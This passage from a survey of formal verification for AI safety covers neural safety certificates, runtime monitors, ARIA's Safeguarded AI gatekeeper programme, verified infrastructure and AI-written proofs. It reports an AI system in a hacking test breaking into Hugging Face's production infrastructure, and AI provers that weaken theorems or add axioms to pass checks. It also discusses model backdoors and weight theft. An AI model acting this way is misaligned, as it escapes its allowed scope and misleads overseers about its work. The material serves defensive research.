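Real systems have several continuous variables, and nobody can guess a suitable function by hand, so researchers train a second neural network to serve as the certificate. In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) train the controller and the certificate together. Their certificate must be non-negative, at most 1 in every starting state and at least β in every unsafe state, and its value must fall in expectation until the system reaches its goal. A certificate that meets these conditions proves that, with probability at least 1 − 1/β, the system reaches its goal without first becoming unsafe, so a 95% guarantee needs β = 20. The drone's certificate works the same way, with β = 100 and every value divided by 100.

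The training works as follows:

1. Divide the space of possible states into boxes, or cells.
2. Use interval bounds, as in neural-network verification, to find how badly each condition could fail anywhere in each cell.
3. Add up these possible violations and adjust both networks to reduce the total.
4. Split the cells where a condition might still fail, merge neighbouring cells that pass comfortably, and repeat.

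If the total reaches zero, every condition holds at every point, so the trained certificate needs no separate check.

The most realistic test was a model of NASA's XV-15, an aircraft whose rotors tilt so it can take off like a helicopter and fly like a plane. The controller had to take the aircraft from near-hover to forward flight despite random disturbances. Kong and colleagues obtained a 95% guarantee with 167,411 cells, which took about 23 hours on a desktop processor. All their simulated flights succeeded.

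This proof covers a learned controller for an aircraft with complicated aerodynamics, but the model has only three state variables. It describes the aircraft's longitudinal motion and leaves out rolls and sideways movement, so the proof is a long way from certifying the whole aircraft.

The method quickly becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. Cutting each variable into 20 intervals produces 8,000 cells for three variables and about 10 trillion for ten. Splitting only the difficult cells helps, but on a standard test problem with five variables, Kong and colleagues still needed 342,208 cells and 32 hours just to certify a given system. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) also identifies verification as the main bottleneck, and replaces SMT solvers with faster linear bounds to handle larger certificate networks.

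Kong and colleagues offer a statistical method for larger systems. It handled a system with ten variables in under ten seconds by checking 100,000 random states. This check shows, with near-certain confidence, that the certificate's conditions hold on all but about 0.13% of the state space. The result is much weaker than a proof, because the bound on the probability of failure applies only if the conditions hold everywhere, and a controller might steer the system into the remaining 0.13%.

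### Systems with thousands of variables

Some systems have a structure that makes the number of variables matter much less. A simple traffic model, for example, is monotone, which means that adding cars to any stretch of road never leads to fewer cars anywhere at the next moment. To check a whole box of traffic states, a verifier can check only the emptiest and fullest corners, because every other state in the box leads to a next state between theirs.

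*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) uses monotonicity to certify a motorway model with 1,000 state variables. If every section starts with a traffic density of at most 5 in the model's units, and the inflow stays within its limit, no section's density ever exceeds 40. The certificate took 151,001 simulator queries and nine minutes. The largest example, a network of oscillators wired like a power grid, had 13,659 variables and took 13 minutes. Two earlier methods ran out of time or memory on these systems.

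The result is impressive but limited. The method handles only dangers that come from too much of something, such as congestion or a drug overdose. It also assumes that the system is monotone without proving it, so users have to know this in advance. The method learns about the system only by querying a simulator, so its guarantee applies to a real motorway only as far as the simulator matches it. Any system can be represented as part of a larger monotone one, so the approach may apply more widely, but the experiments cover only systems that are already monotone.

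The number of variables in a system is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to certify. A three-variable aircraft model took about a hundred times as long to certify as a 13,659-variable oscillator network. Someone entering the field will probably contribute more by finding structure that a proof can use than by running the same search on a larger computer.

### Monitoring the system once it runs

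Engineers can detect some modelling errors after deployment by watching the certificate's value. They can't raise an alarm every time the value goes up, because a gust of wind can raise it even when the model is right. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem with a method that works like betting.

In their example, a robot climbs towards a target in tiny steps and, according to its model, slips backwards 25% of the time. Suppose the monitor starts with one unit of pretend money and always bets half of what it has on a slip. By the rules of the bet, a slip multiplies its money by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875. If slips happen 25% of the time, the average multiplier is 1, so the monitor gains nothing on average. If an unexpected slope makes the robot slip half the time, the money typically grows by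 about 10% per step and passes 20 units after about 32 steps.

The monitor raises an alarm at 20 units. If the certificate is valid, the chance of ever reaching that amount is at most 1 in 20, for the same reason that the drone's chance of crashing is at most 1%. Users who want fewer false alarms can set a higher threshold.

Catching real faults is harder. When Giacobbe and colleagues weakened a standard controller's response by 20%, every version of their monitor detected the problem in all 50 runs, but the median delay ranged from 1,349 to 2,264 observations, depending on the version. When they weakened it by 5%, no version detected the problem in more than 19 of 50 runs. Because of these delays, this kind of monitor is better suited to detecting slow drift than sudden dangers, such as a drone about to hit a wall.

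Shutting down a self-driving car's controller in the middle of a motorway when an alarm goes off would be dangerous, so Dalrymple and colleagues want a trustworthy backup controller that can bring the system to a safe state. They also suggest approving an AI for a limited period and verifying it again before renewal. This reduces n in the discount formula and gives the modellers a chance to correct the model.

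### How the Safeguarded AI programme changed course

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), was meant to be the largest test of these ideas. ARIA is a public body that funds ambitious research, and it also offers jobs and grants in the field. David Dalrymple, known as davidad, published the programme's original thesis in February 2024, when he was its director.

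Dalrymple planned to use frontier AI to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would model the consequences of another AI's actions and let that AI act only within agreed limits. The first part of the programme would build the mathematical languages and tools, the second would train AI to write world models and find proofs, and the third would apply the results to problems such as balancing electricity grids. The machine-learning part was supposed to produce a controller that had proven safety bounds and outperformed uncertified alternatives.

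Dalrymple's larger goal was to persuade governments and companies that they could agree to use powerful AI only behind such gatekeepers. The thesis used a simple game-theoretic model to estimate that such an agreement would be rational if the research took less than 15 years and the restricted systems delivered more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI during that time.

ARIA (2025) planned to give one organisation an £18 million grant for the machine-learning work, from early 2026 to the end of 2027, but cancelled it in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. A dedicated team therefore seemed much less valuable, because ordinary commercial models would probably soon have many of the same abilities. Dalrymple had already thought it more likely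 than not that no applicant would win the grant.

According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA also cancelled a planned second round of application projects on physical systems. First-round projects, such as one on pharmaceutical supply chains, would run to completion. ARIA had hoped to demonstrate a much safer way of providing access to AI than a general-purpose chat service, but it concluded that fast progress had disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. This is a sensible reason to change plans, because a gatekeeper restrains only the people who choose to use one. If attackers can get powerful AI elsewhere, protecting their targets becomes more urgent.

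Dalrymple then moved to an advisory role, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, became director. The new thesis of May 2026, by Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, confirms that the £18 million went to tooling. It also acknowledges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and makes society's resilience the new priority. The tooling work has four areas:

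- Theory: a common formal language for combining different kinds of model, such as differential equations, software and neural networks.
- Infrastructure: a shared store of models, specifications and certificates in which many AI agents can work at once, and which can require a valid proof before it accepts a change.
- Interaction: tools that help people write specifications and find hidden assumptions in them.
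- Socio-technical integration: ways for affected groups to agree on acceptable risks, and for one organisation to trust another's proofs.

The first application is cybersecurity. By late 2026, ARIA was inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week sprints, with a separate team trying to break the results. Physical systems remain a later goal, and Ammann still expects neural certificates to be important for them.

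Because ARIA changed course, the boldest claim of the 2024 thesis, that a certified controller can outperform uncertified ones in a valuable real-world setting, has not had the large test ARIA planned. ARIA gave strategic reasons for the change, and the technical research has continued elsewhere, so the change doesn't show that certificates fail.

### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

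Sceptics doubt that such a test could have succeeded outside narrow settings. A proof applies only to a model of the world, and they see three obstacles to making that model good enough. Sciences such as biology have no complete set of rules. Even with the rules, nobody could measure a human body precisely enough to predict how it would respond to a new molecule. And the world contains too many interacting systems for any model to include them all.

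*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues), which Omohundro and Ammann co-authored, answers some of this. On the first point, it argues that today's physics appears completely accurate under the conditions in which AI systems operate, and that modellers could in principle prove that a simpler model is a sound approximation of it. But the paper calls this "very ambitious" because of the computation involved, and concedes that even perfect physics wouldn't show whether a molecule is toxic, since that depends on facts about human cells. Modellers who know the fundamental laws therefore still need measurements, and the sceptics are right about most of biology.

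Steve Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark have a more practical answer, which is to design machines so that proofs about them are easy. Engineers would start with simple sensors, memory chips and processors, each with a proof based on its physics and a way to reveal tampering, and combine them into larger systems. This is a good reply where engineers control the design, because although Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, they can avoid programs that are hard to analyse. However, they can't make proofs easier by redesigning parts of the environment such as pedestrians, the weather or the human immune system.

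In DNA synthesis, the difficulty and usefulness of a safety proof depend on exactly what it claims. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine an AI that keeps the risk of each new DNA sequence below a set limit, but this requires a model of how molecular structures cause disease, which nobody has. In a much easier version, a biosafety board approves a list of safe sequences, and engineers only need to prove that the machine refuses everything else. That proof looks feasible, at least for the software. But it doesn't cover the board's mistakes in judging which sequences are safe, and researchers can't make a new sequence until the board approves it.

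The third obstacle, complexity, affects even pure software. A program that sends only ordinary requests to other computers could still send a sequence that triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database. Proving that the program never causes such damage would require a world model containing the code of every system it might contact. Proving that a program resists attack is much easier, because its own code is available and the proof can cover every possible input.

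Dalrymple and colleagues make three replies to the charge that the world is too complex:

- A world model can include its own uncertainty. This works when modellers can put a limit on the uncertainty, as with gusts of up to 20%. It doesn't help with a danger that nobody has thought of, because there is no basis for choosing ε.
- If an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This reply is weak. An attacker needs one plan that works, while a verifier has to cover every plan. And a model inside an AI may be impossible for people to audit.
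- Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, and it is a real advantage, since people can challenge and monitor a written assumption. But it doesn't make the assumptions correct, or show that writing them all down is affordable.

Covering every possible behaviour can also make a controller too cautious to be practical. If a model allows any pedestrian to step into the road at any moment, a provably safe car would have to crawl past every occupied pavement, because a car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 12 metres to brake even with an instant reaction. To let it drive normally, the modellers have to assume that pedestrians usually behave sensibly, and the guarantee then depends on that assumption.

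The programme's own documents acknowledge some of these limits. Dalrymple wanted early applications to be "known in principle" and "predictable in principle", which excludes most of the sceptics' examples. Ammann suggests that for scientific models with uncertain causes, the goal may have to shift from proving a model correct to proving it consistent. World models are credible for engineered systems with well-understood physics and clear limits on outside disturbances. Nobody has shown how to build a world model that would support a useful proof about a general-purpose AI agent acting freely among people.

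Cybersecurity suits the method better than most physical problems do. A firewall can receive an enormous variety of messages, but each is a finite string of bits, so a proof can cover them all without predicting who will send what. The designers also know the firewall's exact code, and manufacturers specify how the processor should run it.

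## Verifying the software and hardware that run AI

Large language models run on the same kinds of chips, operating systems and servers as other programs. A proof about this hardware or software can show that outsiders can't copy the model by a particular route, or that the model can't reach files it has no permission to use. It doesn't show that the model is honest or gives good advice.

### Theft, sabotage and attacks by AI

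Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, defines five levels of security. A level 1 system can hold off amateurs, a level 3 system can hold off cybercrime groups and insiders, and a level 5 system can hold off a state that has made it a priority target. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates that most leading AI companies are finishing level 2 or moving into level 3. This is one person's guess, as companies don't publish this information.

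The RAND report describes 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories, according to *Picking AI's Brain* by the law firm Hogan Lovells. One category is running unauthorised code, usually by exploiting a bug. A proof can rule out whole classes of such bugs. But verification can be only part of a defence against theft. Another category is compromising credentials, and a verified operating system will let in a thief who has an administrator's password, because its specification allows administrators in.

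An attacker might also tamper with a model instead of stealing it, giving it a backdoor (a hidden behaviour triggered by a secret signal) or a secret loyalty to some person or group. *AI Integrity*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, lists secure infrastructure as one of four defences against this. The others include testing models for malicious behaviour and monitoring them in use. The paper describes all four as badly underdeveloped and unlikely to improve enough through market incentives alone.

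AI systems can also be the attackers. In summer 2026, a system using OpenAI's models was being tested for hacking ability when it found a loophole and broke into the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* from Tech Policy Press. Hugging Face contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI linked it to the test. Better isolation around the test could have prevented the intrusion, and better software at Hugging Face might have too.

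A proof can block even attacks that nobody anticipated, as *Subversion resistance for free from formal verification* points out, provided that the specification forbids the harm they would cause. This helps against an attacker who may be more inventive than the defenders.

### What to specify at each layer

An AI service depends on several layers of hardware and software, and a flaw in one can invalidate a proof about another. The table gives a useful specification for each layer.

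| Layer | What a useful specification states | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Each instruction does what the manual describes, and programs can't reach memory assigned to others | Wrong results, or one program reads another's secrets |
| Firmware, which starts the machine | The machine starts only approved software and refuses old, vulnerable versions | An attacker's code survives a complete reinstallation |
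| Operating system | A program can use only the files, memory and devices it has permission for | A hacked program copies the weights |
| Isolation between customers | One customer's data never affects what another can observe | One customer reads another's prompts |
| Compiler | The machine code behaves as the source code requires | A correct program becomes an insecure one |
| Inference server, which runs the model for users | Each answer depends only on the current request and the approved model, and goes only to the person who asked | Private data turns up in a stranger's answer |

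Chipmakers already verify small blocks of a processor, such as the unit that divides decimal numbers, but they still rely on random simulation to check the whole design. AI also relies on GPUs, which run short programs that multiply large tables of numbers. *A Team of Researchers from Columbia and CertiK Introduce TensorLean* (Sutter, 2026) describes a tool that checks these programs in PTX, a low-level language for Nvidia's chips. The tool proved 83 of 149 programs correct and exposed 38 bugs. Nvidia's compiler then translates PTX into the chip's instructions, so a proof about the PTX program applies to what the chip runs only if the compiler translates it correctly.

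Isolation is harder to define than it looks. The standard definition, noninterference, compares two possible runs of the same machine. Suppose Alice and Bob share a server, and s and t are two states of it that differ only in Alice's data. The server isolates Bob from Alice if, for every such pair and any number of steps,

> view(s) = view(t) implies view(run(s)) = view(run(t))

where "view" is everything Bob can observe. A server that displays the total number of requests to all customers fails this test, because Bob's number goes up when Alice sends something. A tester who watches one run can't see a violation, since the property is about pairs of runs.

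Perfect isolation is often impractical on shared machines, so engineers may instead limit how fast information can leak. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, suggests verifying mechanisms that cap the rate at which information passes between AI agents on the same system. Whether a cap is low enough depends partly on the size of the secret. At one bit per second, an attacker would need about 250,000 years to extract a terabyte of weights but less than five minutes to extract a 256-bit encryption key. The cap would not protect the weights if the attacker could use that key to decrypt a stored copy of them.

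The agenda also proposes a verified limit on how much data a machine or an AI agent can upload to outside networks. At 10 gigabytes a day, stealing a terabyte would take 100 days, which gives defenders time to notice. The same limit would allow roughly 2.5 billion tokens of ordinary text a day, so a small service could work normally. The agenda further suggests strict boundaries between AI agents that work together, and logs that are proven complete so that an intruder can't erase the evidence.

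### seL4: 8,700 lines of code and 20 person-years

The best evidence that people can verify a real operating system is seL4, a microkernel. The kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the machine, and a microkernel keeps this part as small as possible. Device drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs, so a bug in a driver doesn't give an attacker control of the whole machine. seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly, while Linux has tens of millions of lines.

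A team at NICTA, an Australian research institute, completed the main proof in 2009 with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. The team first wrote an abstract specification of what each request to the kernel should do. It then proved refinement, which means that the C code can do only what the specification allows. Because the specification never allows a crash or an access to invalid memory, the proof rules out both.

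The proof had about 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of C. Anthropic estimates that it took 20 person-years. About nine went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. Writing the kernel itself took only about two. Testing had found 16 bugs in the C code, and the verification found another 144.

The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware were correct. Later work proved that the kernel enforces integrity and confidentiality, meaning that programs can't change or read data without permission. For some processors, researchers also checked the compiled machine code against the C code, so the proof no longer has to assume that the compiler is correct. But the original proofs cover a kernel running on a single processor core, and AI servers have dozens of cores.

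### HACMS: attackers against a verified helicopter

A kernel isn't useful by itself, so the US defence research agency DARPA tested whether verified components could protect a whole vehicle. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) ran from 2012 to 2017, and Kathleen Fisher was its first manager.

The aircraft team started with a small commercial-style quadcopter, which a red team (professional hackers working for the programme) could take over easily. Engineers then rebuilt the software in programming languages that rule out common memory errors, proved properties of the system's design, and later ran critical parts on seL4. The red team had six weeks and the full source code but found no way to take control.

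The team next moved to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly without a pilot. This time the red team began inside the aircraft's computer, with full control of a Linux system that handled the camera. They could crash that system, but they couldn't break out of it or disturb the flight.

Nobody had verified Linux or the camera software. The engineers put this old code in a sealed compartment and relied on seL4 to contain it. An AI company could do the same with software that is too large to verify, including the model. It would then focus its proofs mainly on the isolation between the compartments and the code that passes data between them.

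HACMS is good evidence that this approach makes attacks much harder, because the same kind of team succeeded before the changes and failed after them. It's weaker evidence of complete security, because a state with a serious interest in the target could spend much longer than six weeks on it, and the tests predate AI systems that search for vulnerabilities. An aircraft computer also runs fairly stable software with a few known jobs, whereas a data centre changes constantly.

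The techniques have spread since then. According to SRI International, engineers now almost routinely verify real-time operating systems and separation kernels, which divide a machine into sealed compartments. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) calls formal methods the "gold standard" for high-assurance software. Even so, few organisations could justify spending 20 person-years to verify 8,700 lines of code.

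### Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine

Cloud providers have a stronger financial reason than most to pay for proofs. They rent parts of the same computer to different customers, including AI companies, and one failure to isolate those customers from each other could affect thousands of them. Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine is a small piece of software that keeps customers' virtual machines apart.

*Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus* (Parno, 2026) describes Amazon's use of the verifier Verus on key components of the engine. Like Dafny, Verus relies on an SMT solver. Programmers write the specification and hints next to the code in Rust, a language that already prevents many memory errors. The compiler leaves both out of the finished program, so they don't slow it down.

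Verus proves that these components meet their specifications for every input. This guarantee depends on Verus, its solver and the Rust compiler working correctly, and on the processor enforcing memory protection. It also depends on the specification describing isolation correctly, which is the world-specification gap again. The rest of Amazon's cloud, such as the system that controls which employees may change a customer's settings, needs its own protection.

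Nitro matters to someone choosing a career because Amazon uses verified code in a service it sells, whereas seL4 began as research and HACMS was a military demonstration.

### A data centre designed for proof

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) extends the idea to a whole building designed for security level 5. The building would run trained models but not train them, which keeps the software simpler. Its designers would strip every component down to the features it needs and use formal methods on the most critical components, from the overall concept down to the circuits.

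The design divides the data centre into areas connected by data diodes, devices that physically let data travel in only one direction. A diode can carry requests in without letting anyone pull the weights out along the same line. But a useful service also has to send answers out, so RAND wants formally verified protocols for everything that crosses between areas.

This security would heavily restrict how the data centre operates, with limited connections, fixed software and tight controls on who can enter. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that it won't suit most services. RAND argues that builders could start now with proven technology, but its next step is detailed design and prototyping. It has proposed what to prove, but nobody has yet produced the proofs for a complete facility.

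RAND's *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), by Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving, examines whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure that AI runs on. The answer isn't obvious. In IAPS's *Expert Survey*, 53 specialists in 2025 rated weight security, supply-chain integrity and confidential computing (processing data that the machine's owner can't read) as highly important but hard to make progress on. The survey covered these problems in general, so it doesn't show that verification would fail, and its ratings predate most of the recent progress in AI-written proofs.

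The HighVoltage project tests tractability more directly. RAND conceived and funded it, and the company Galois and the AI company Math, Inc. are carrying it out. They want to show that AI can cut verification from person-years to person-days, according to Galois' *High Voltage*. Their target is about 1,200 lines of Linux code that set up connections for WireGuard, a widely used system for encrypted networking. At seL4's rate of 435 lines per person-year, verifying them would take nearly three person-years. Because this is existing C code that was not designed for proof, it is a harder and more relevant test than a newly written program.

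### Proving that an AI service doesn't keep prompts

Many AI providers promise "zero data retention", meaning they won't store what customers send, but customers usually can't check this. In *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference*, Kang (2026) reports that OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers, removed 125 services from its zero-retention list in November 2026 after evidence of privacy failures. One provider, MiniMax, had saved links from users' prompts and later opened them.

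A common technical remedy is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor whose memory the provider can't read. The processor can also sign a report that identifies the software running inside, which is called remote attestation. But the report doesn't show whether that software keeps prompts private, so an approved program that logs every prompt would still pass attestation.

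Daniel Kang's group at the University of Illinois fills this gap with a proof about the program itself. The complete argument has three links:

1. A machine-checked proof shows how a particular program handles private data.
2. The processor attests that this exact program is running, and ties the program to an encryption key.
3. The customer's software checks both before it sends anything, and encrypts the request with that key.

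The group built two systems. One is Verity, an inference service designed to be formally verified. It runs Qwen3-0.6B, a model with about 600 million parameters. The group proved that every successful answer depends only on the current request and the approved model, and that it goes back through the requesting customer's encrypted channel.

This property is stronger than memory safety. As a language model generates text, it stores intermediate results in a cache to avoid recomputing them. If the server reuses that memory for Bob after Alice has asked about her medical records, a bug could make the model read Alice's entries while answering Bob. A proof of memory safety wouldn't rule out this bug, because every memory access is to a valid address. Verity's specification forbids it by requiring that Bob's answer depend only on his request and the model.

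The second system, Bastion, works on a program that wasn't written with verification in mind. Kang's group and the company Intrinsic Technologies verified the compiled form of llama2.c, a compact open-source program that runs Llama 2 models, without changing it. They proved that it can't create, modify or delete files, and that it can send output only into one private pipe, a channel to another program. The result holds for any weights in the standard layout of the 7-billion-parameter model, so even weights an attacker had tampered with couldn't make the program save a prompt to disk.

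Bastion doesn't prove that the answers are correct, and the program at the other end of the connection needs separate checking. Both systems assume that the trusted hardware works and that customers check the attestation. They are also small. Commercial services run models hundreds of times larger than Verity's, spread over many GPUs, with software that handles thousands of requests at once.

Researchers have started on that larger problem. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project at Imperial College London and EPFL in Switzerland, funded by ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. The project aims to build an inference server with machine-checked guarantees. Its concerns include isolation between customers who share a GPU and attacks that shut down the service.

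Another approach relies less on trusted hardware. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a particular model and then attach to each response a cryptographic proof that this model produced it. This would catch a provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, or an attacker who alters the answer on its way to the user. Anthropic thinks it could also help check whether companies comply with limits on AI development. But the provider has to compute a new proof for every response, while a proof about software covers every future run. The two methods also solve different problems, since proving which model wrote an answer doesn't show that the provider deleted the prompt.

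### Side channels

When verified infrastructure fails, the cause is usually something the proof doesn't cover. seL4's confidentiality proof, for example, leaves out timing. In 2014 David Cock and colleagues used 2,000 hours of measurements on seL4 to show, without contradicting the proof, that programs could still pass information to each other through the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that they share. One program fills the cache, and the other can tell from its own delays which parts are in use. Several defences the researchers tried worked well on older processors but less well on newer ones.

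In November 2025, Microsoft researchers described Whisper Leak, an attack on encrypted conversations with chatbots. Chatbots typically send their answers a few words at a time, and the researchers found that the size and timing of the encrypted packets often reveal whether a conversation is about a chosen topic. A proof that the server encrypts every answer correctly wouldn't stop this attack.

Trusted execution environments have a more serious weakness. In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The team recovered secret keys that processors use to sign attestation reports. Someone with such a key could forge a report, which is the second link in Kang's argument, and customers would send their prompts to an unverified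 program while every check passed. The attack requires physical access to the server, but the provider has that access, and the checks are meant to work even if customers don't trust the provider.

Engineers can include some side channels in the specification. Verified Garbage (2026) is an experimental cryptography library in which AI wrote all the code. Its Lean proofs show that each routine computes the right result and runs in constant time, meaning that its timing doesn't depend on the secret data. The proofs use formal models of six families of processor instructions. If a real chip takes longer on some values than the model assumes, its timing can leak information about the secret data. Constant-time code also doesn't prevent leaks through power use or radio emissions, so defenders still need to measure real machines.

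### Unverified neighbours and changing code

Attackers can also bypass a verified component. Kang cites an incident in November 2026 at Phala, a company that offers private AI services, in which an attacker could read users' requests although the trusted hardware worked as designed. Kang's group had earlier audited six such services and found nine recurring types of failure. In some cases the checks passed even though the service was running a different model, or even though there was no evidence that the processor and the GPU had taken part in the same computation. Verifying each component separately wouldn't have caught these failures, because they lie in how the components fit together.

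Someone therefore has to write a specification for the whole system and show that the components' guarantees together satisfy it. The 2026 paper *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* attempts this on a small scale. It describes how one formal-methods specialist, working for five weeks with AI on ordinary consumer subscriptions, built and verified every layer from an application down to a chip design ready for manufacture. The author doesn't claim that others could repeat this. A new design also avoids the hardest part of securing an existing data centre, which is the old software its customers depend on.

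Maintaining proofs is a less dramatic problem but probably a more common one, because a proof applies to only one version of the code. When the seL4 team added a new kind of permission for replying to messages, the change affected less than 5% of the code, but verifying it again took about a person-year, or 17% of the effort for the original refinement proof. The new permission broke assumptions that proofs throughout the kernel relied on. Small local changes took much less work, so the effort depends more on how many assumptions a change affects than on how many lines it adds.

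Inference servers change far more often than seL4 does, because engineers keep adding support for new models and GPUs, and new ways to save memory. Galois' *Formal Verification Benchmarks Are the Key to Ironclad Software Infrastructure* lists changing code among the parts of real verification that current tests of AI provers neglect. RAND's data centre largely avoids the problem by keeping its software unchanged, but a commercial provider that did this would soon fall behind its competitors.

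A team under pressure to release an update might also skip the proof or quietly weaken the specification until the new code passes. Attestation helps with skipped proofs because it identifies the exact program, so customers can refuse any version without a proof. It doesn't help with a weakened specification, so someone still has to read the new one and notice which guarantees were dropped.

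## Specifying and checking code when AI writes the proofs

A company that updates its inference server every week can't wait a year for each new proof. Language models can now write many proofs fast enough that it wouldn't have to. People still have to decide what to prove and make sure the formal statement means what they intended.

### Propose, check, read the error, try again

A team that verifies a program with AI typically works like this:

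1. A person writes the specification, or approves one that an AI drafted, and locks it so that the AI can't change it.
2. The model proposes a proof.
3. The proof assistant checks every step. If a step fails, it returns an error showing where the proof broke and what remains to be proved.
4. The model reads the error and tries again, perhaps by proving a smaller lemma first.

Large projects run this loop with many AI agents at once. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic used a team of agents that produced about six billion tokens in a little under two weeks.

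The model can be quite unreliable and still find a proof. If each attempt at a lemma has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 500 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%. Failed attempts cost money but do no harm, because the checker rejects them. With ordinary AI-written code, a person would have to find a good answer among the 500. Kleppmann would therefore choose AI-written code with a proof over handwritten code without one.

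People have to trust the kernel, the part of the proof assistant that decides whether a proof is valid. It is small enough for experts to inspect. Slides from Lean (2026) list several independent kernels, written in C++, Rust and Lean itself. If one kernel accepts a proof that another rejects, at least one of them has a bug.

Nothing comparable protects the specification. The same slides include a theorem about a Lean version of zlib, a widely used compression library. In simplified form, it is

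> decompress(compress(data)) = data

for all data up to a chosen size. Two functions that simply return their input would satisfy this, although they compress nothing. So would a compressor with its own private format that no other program can read. Someone who needs real zlib files has to add a condition that the output follows the public standard.

An AI may also weaken the theorem to make it easier to prove. Tolmach and Klaus point out that an agent rewarded for finishing a proof has an incentive to do this instead of reporting a bug. The AI could also add an axiom, a statement the checker accepts without proof. Anthropic guarded against both in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A separate program confirmed that the theorem matched the statement in Lean's standard mathematics library, and the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

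### How Anthropic and Theorem turned tests into theorems

Famous theorems have agreed statements, but most open-source libraries have no formal specification. Many do have fuzz tests, which are short programs that pass a string of bytes to part of a library and fail if something goes wrong. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on open-source software with huge numbers of generated inputs.

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a company that builds AI for program verification, published a project that uses these tests as specifications. The author of a fuzz test wants no input to make it fail, and the team converted that wish into a theorem about the compiled program:

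> for every input x smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally when it runs on x

Exiting normally means no crash, no memory-safety error and no failed assertion (a check that a programmer wrote into the code). The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never test them all. Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq's kernel checked them.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work covered 239 tests in 123 libraries and took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the proofs at about 180 million lines of Rocq, including around 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. The total is about 900 times the length of the main seL4 proof.

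The comparison with seL4 somewhat overstates the AI's achievement. Proofs about machine code contain many small, repetitive steps, and the seL4 team proved that its kernel does only what a full specification allows, which is much more than proving that it doesn't crash. But the seL4 proof took 20 person-years, so the reduction in labor is still enormous.

The loop can never prove a false theorem, and the place where it gets stuck often points to a bug. Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files, where certain inputs made the program write beyond the memory set aside for them. The proofs in these cases apply to the repaired code, so anyone running the old version has no guarantee.

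The project has several other limits:

- The theorems cover particular tests, so a function that no test calls could still crash.
- The model of the computer has one thread, a fixed amount of memory and no hardware faults. It also leaves out dynamic linking, in which a program loads shared code as it runs. Real servers usually run many threads and load shared code.
- The proofs are about machine code for RISC-V, an open chip design. Most servers use x86 or Arm chips, which need different machine code and therefore different proofs. Leip and colleagues chose x86 for their own project because it is so widely used, although it is notably harder to model.
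- A program can exit normally and still give the wrong answer. A login function that accepts every password never crashes.

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) studies faults of the last kind. It defines logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with a program's implicit rules, and explains that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A proof will also miss these bugs unless someone writes the rules into the specification.

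For one component, the zlib code in the Linux kernel, Claude also proved that the code follows the published standard for the format, which rules out the private-format trick. Anthropic is publishing the project's trusted components, the proofs for programs that needed no changes, and the specifications it couldn't prove. It has invited others to check them.

### Signal, Anneal and Irving's forecasts

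A team at Google proved properties closer to what users care about. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) verified libsignal, the main implementation of the protocol behind the encrypted messaging app Signal. The proved properties include forward secrecy, which means someone who steals today's keys still can't read earlier messages, and post-compromise security, which means a conversation can become private again after a break-in. The proofs apply to the unmodified machine code for 64-bit Arm chips.

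A person guided one AI agent as it wrote the specifications in Lean. A team of other agents then searched for proofs on their own, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and chip model. At 100 lines an hour, a careful reader could read the trusted part in about seven weeks of full-time work. Nobody needs to read the proofs, which would take more than 30 years at that rate.

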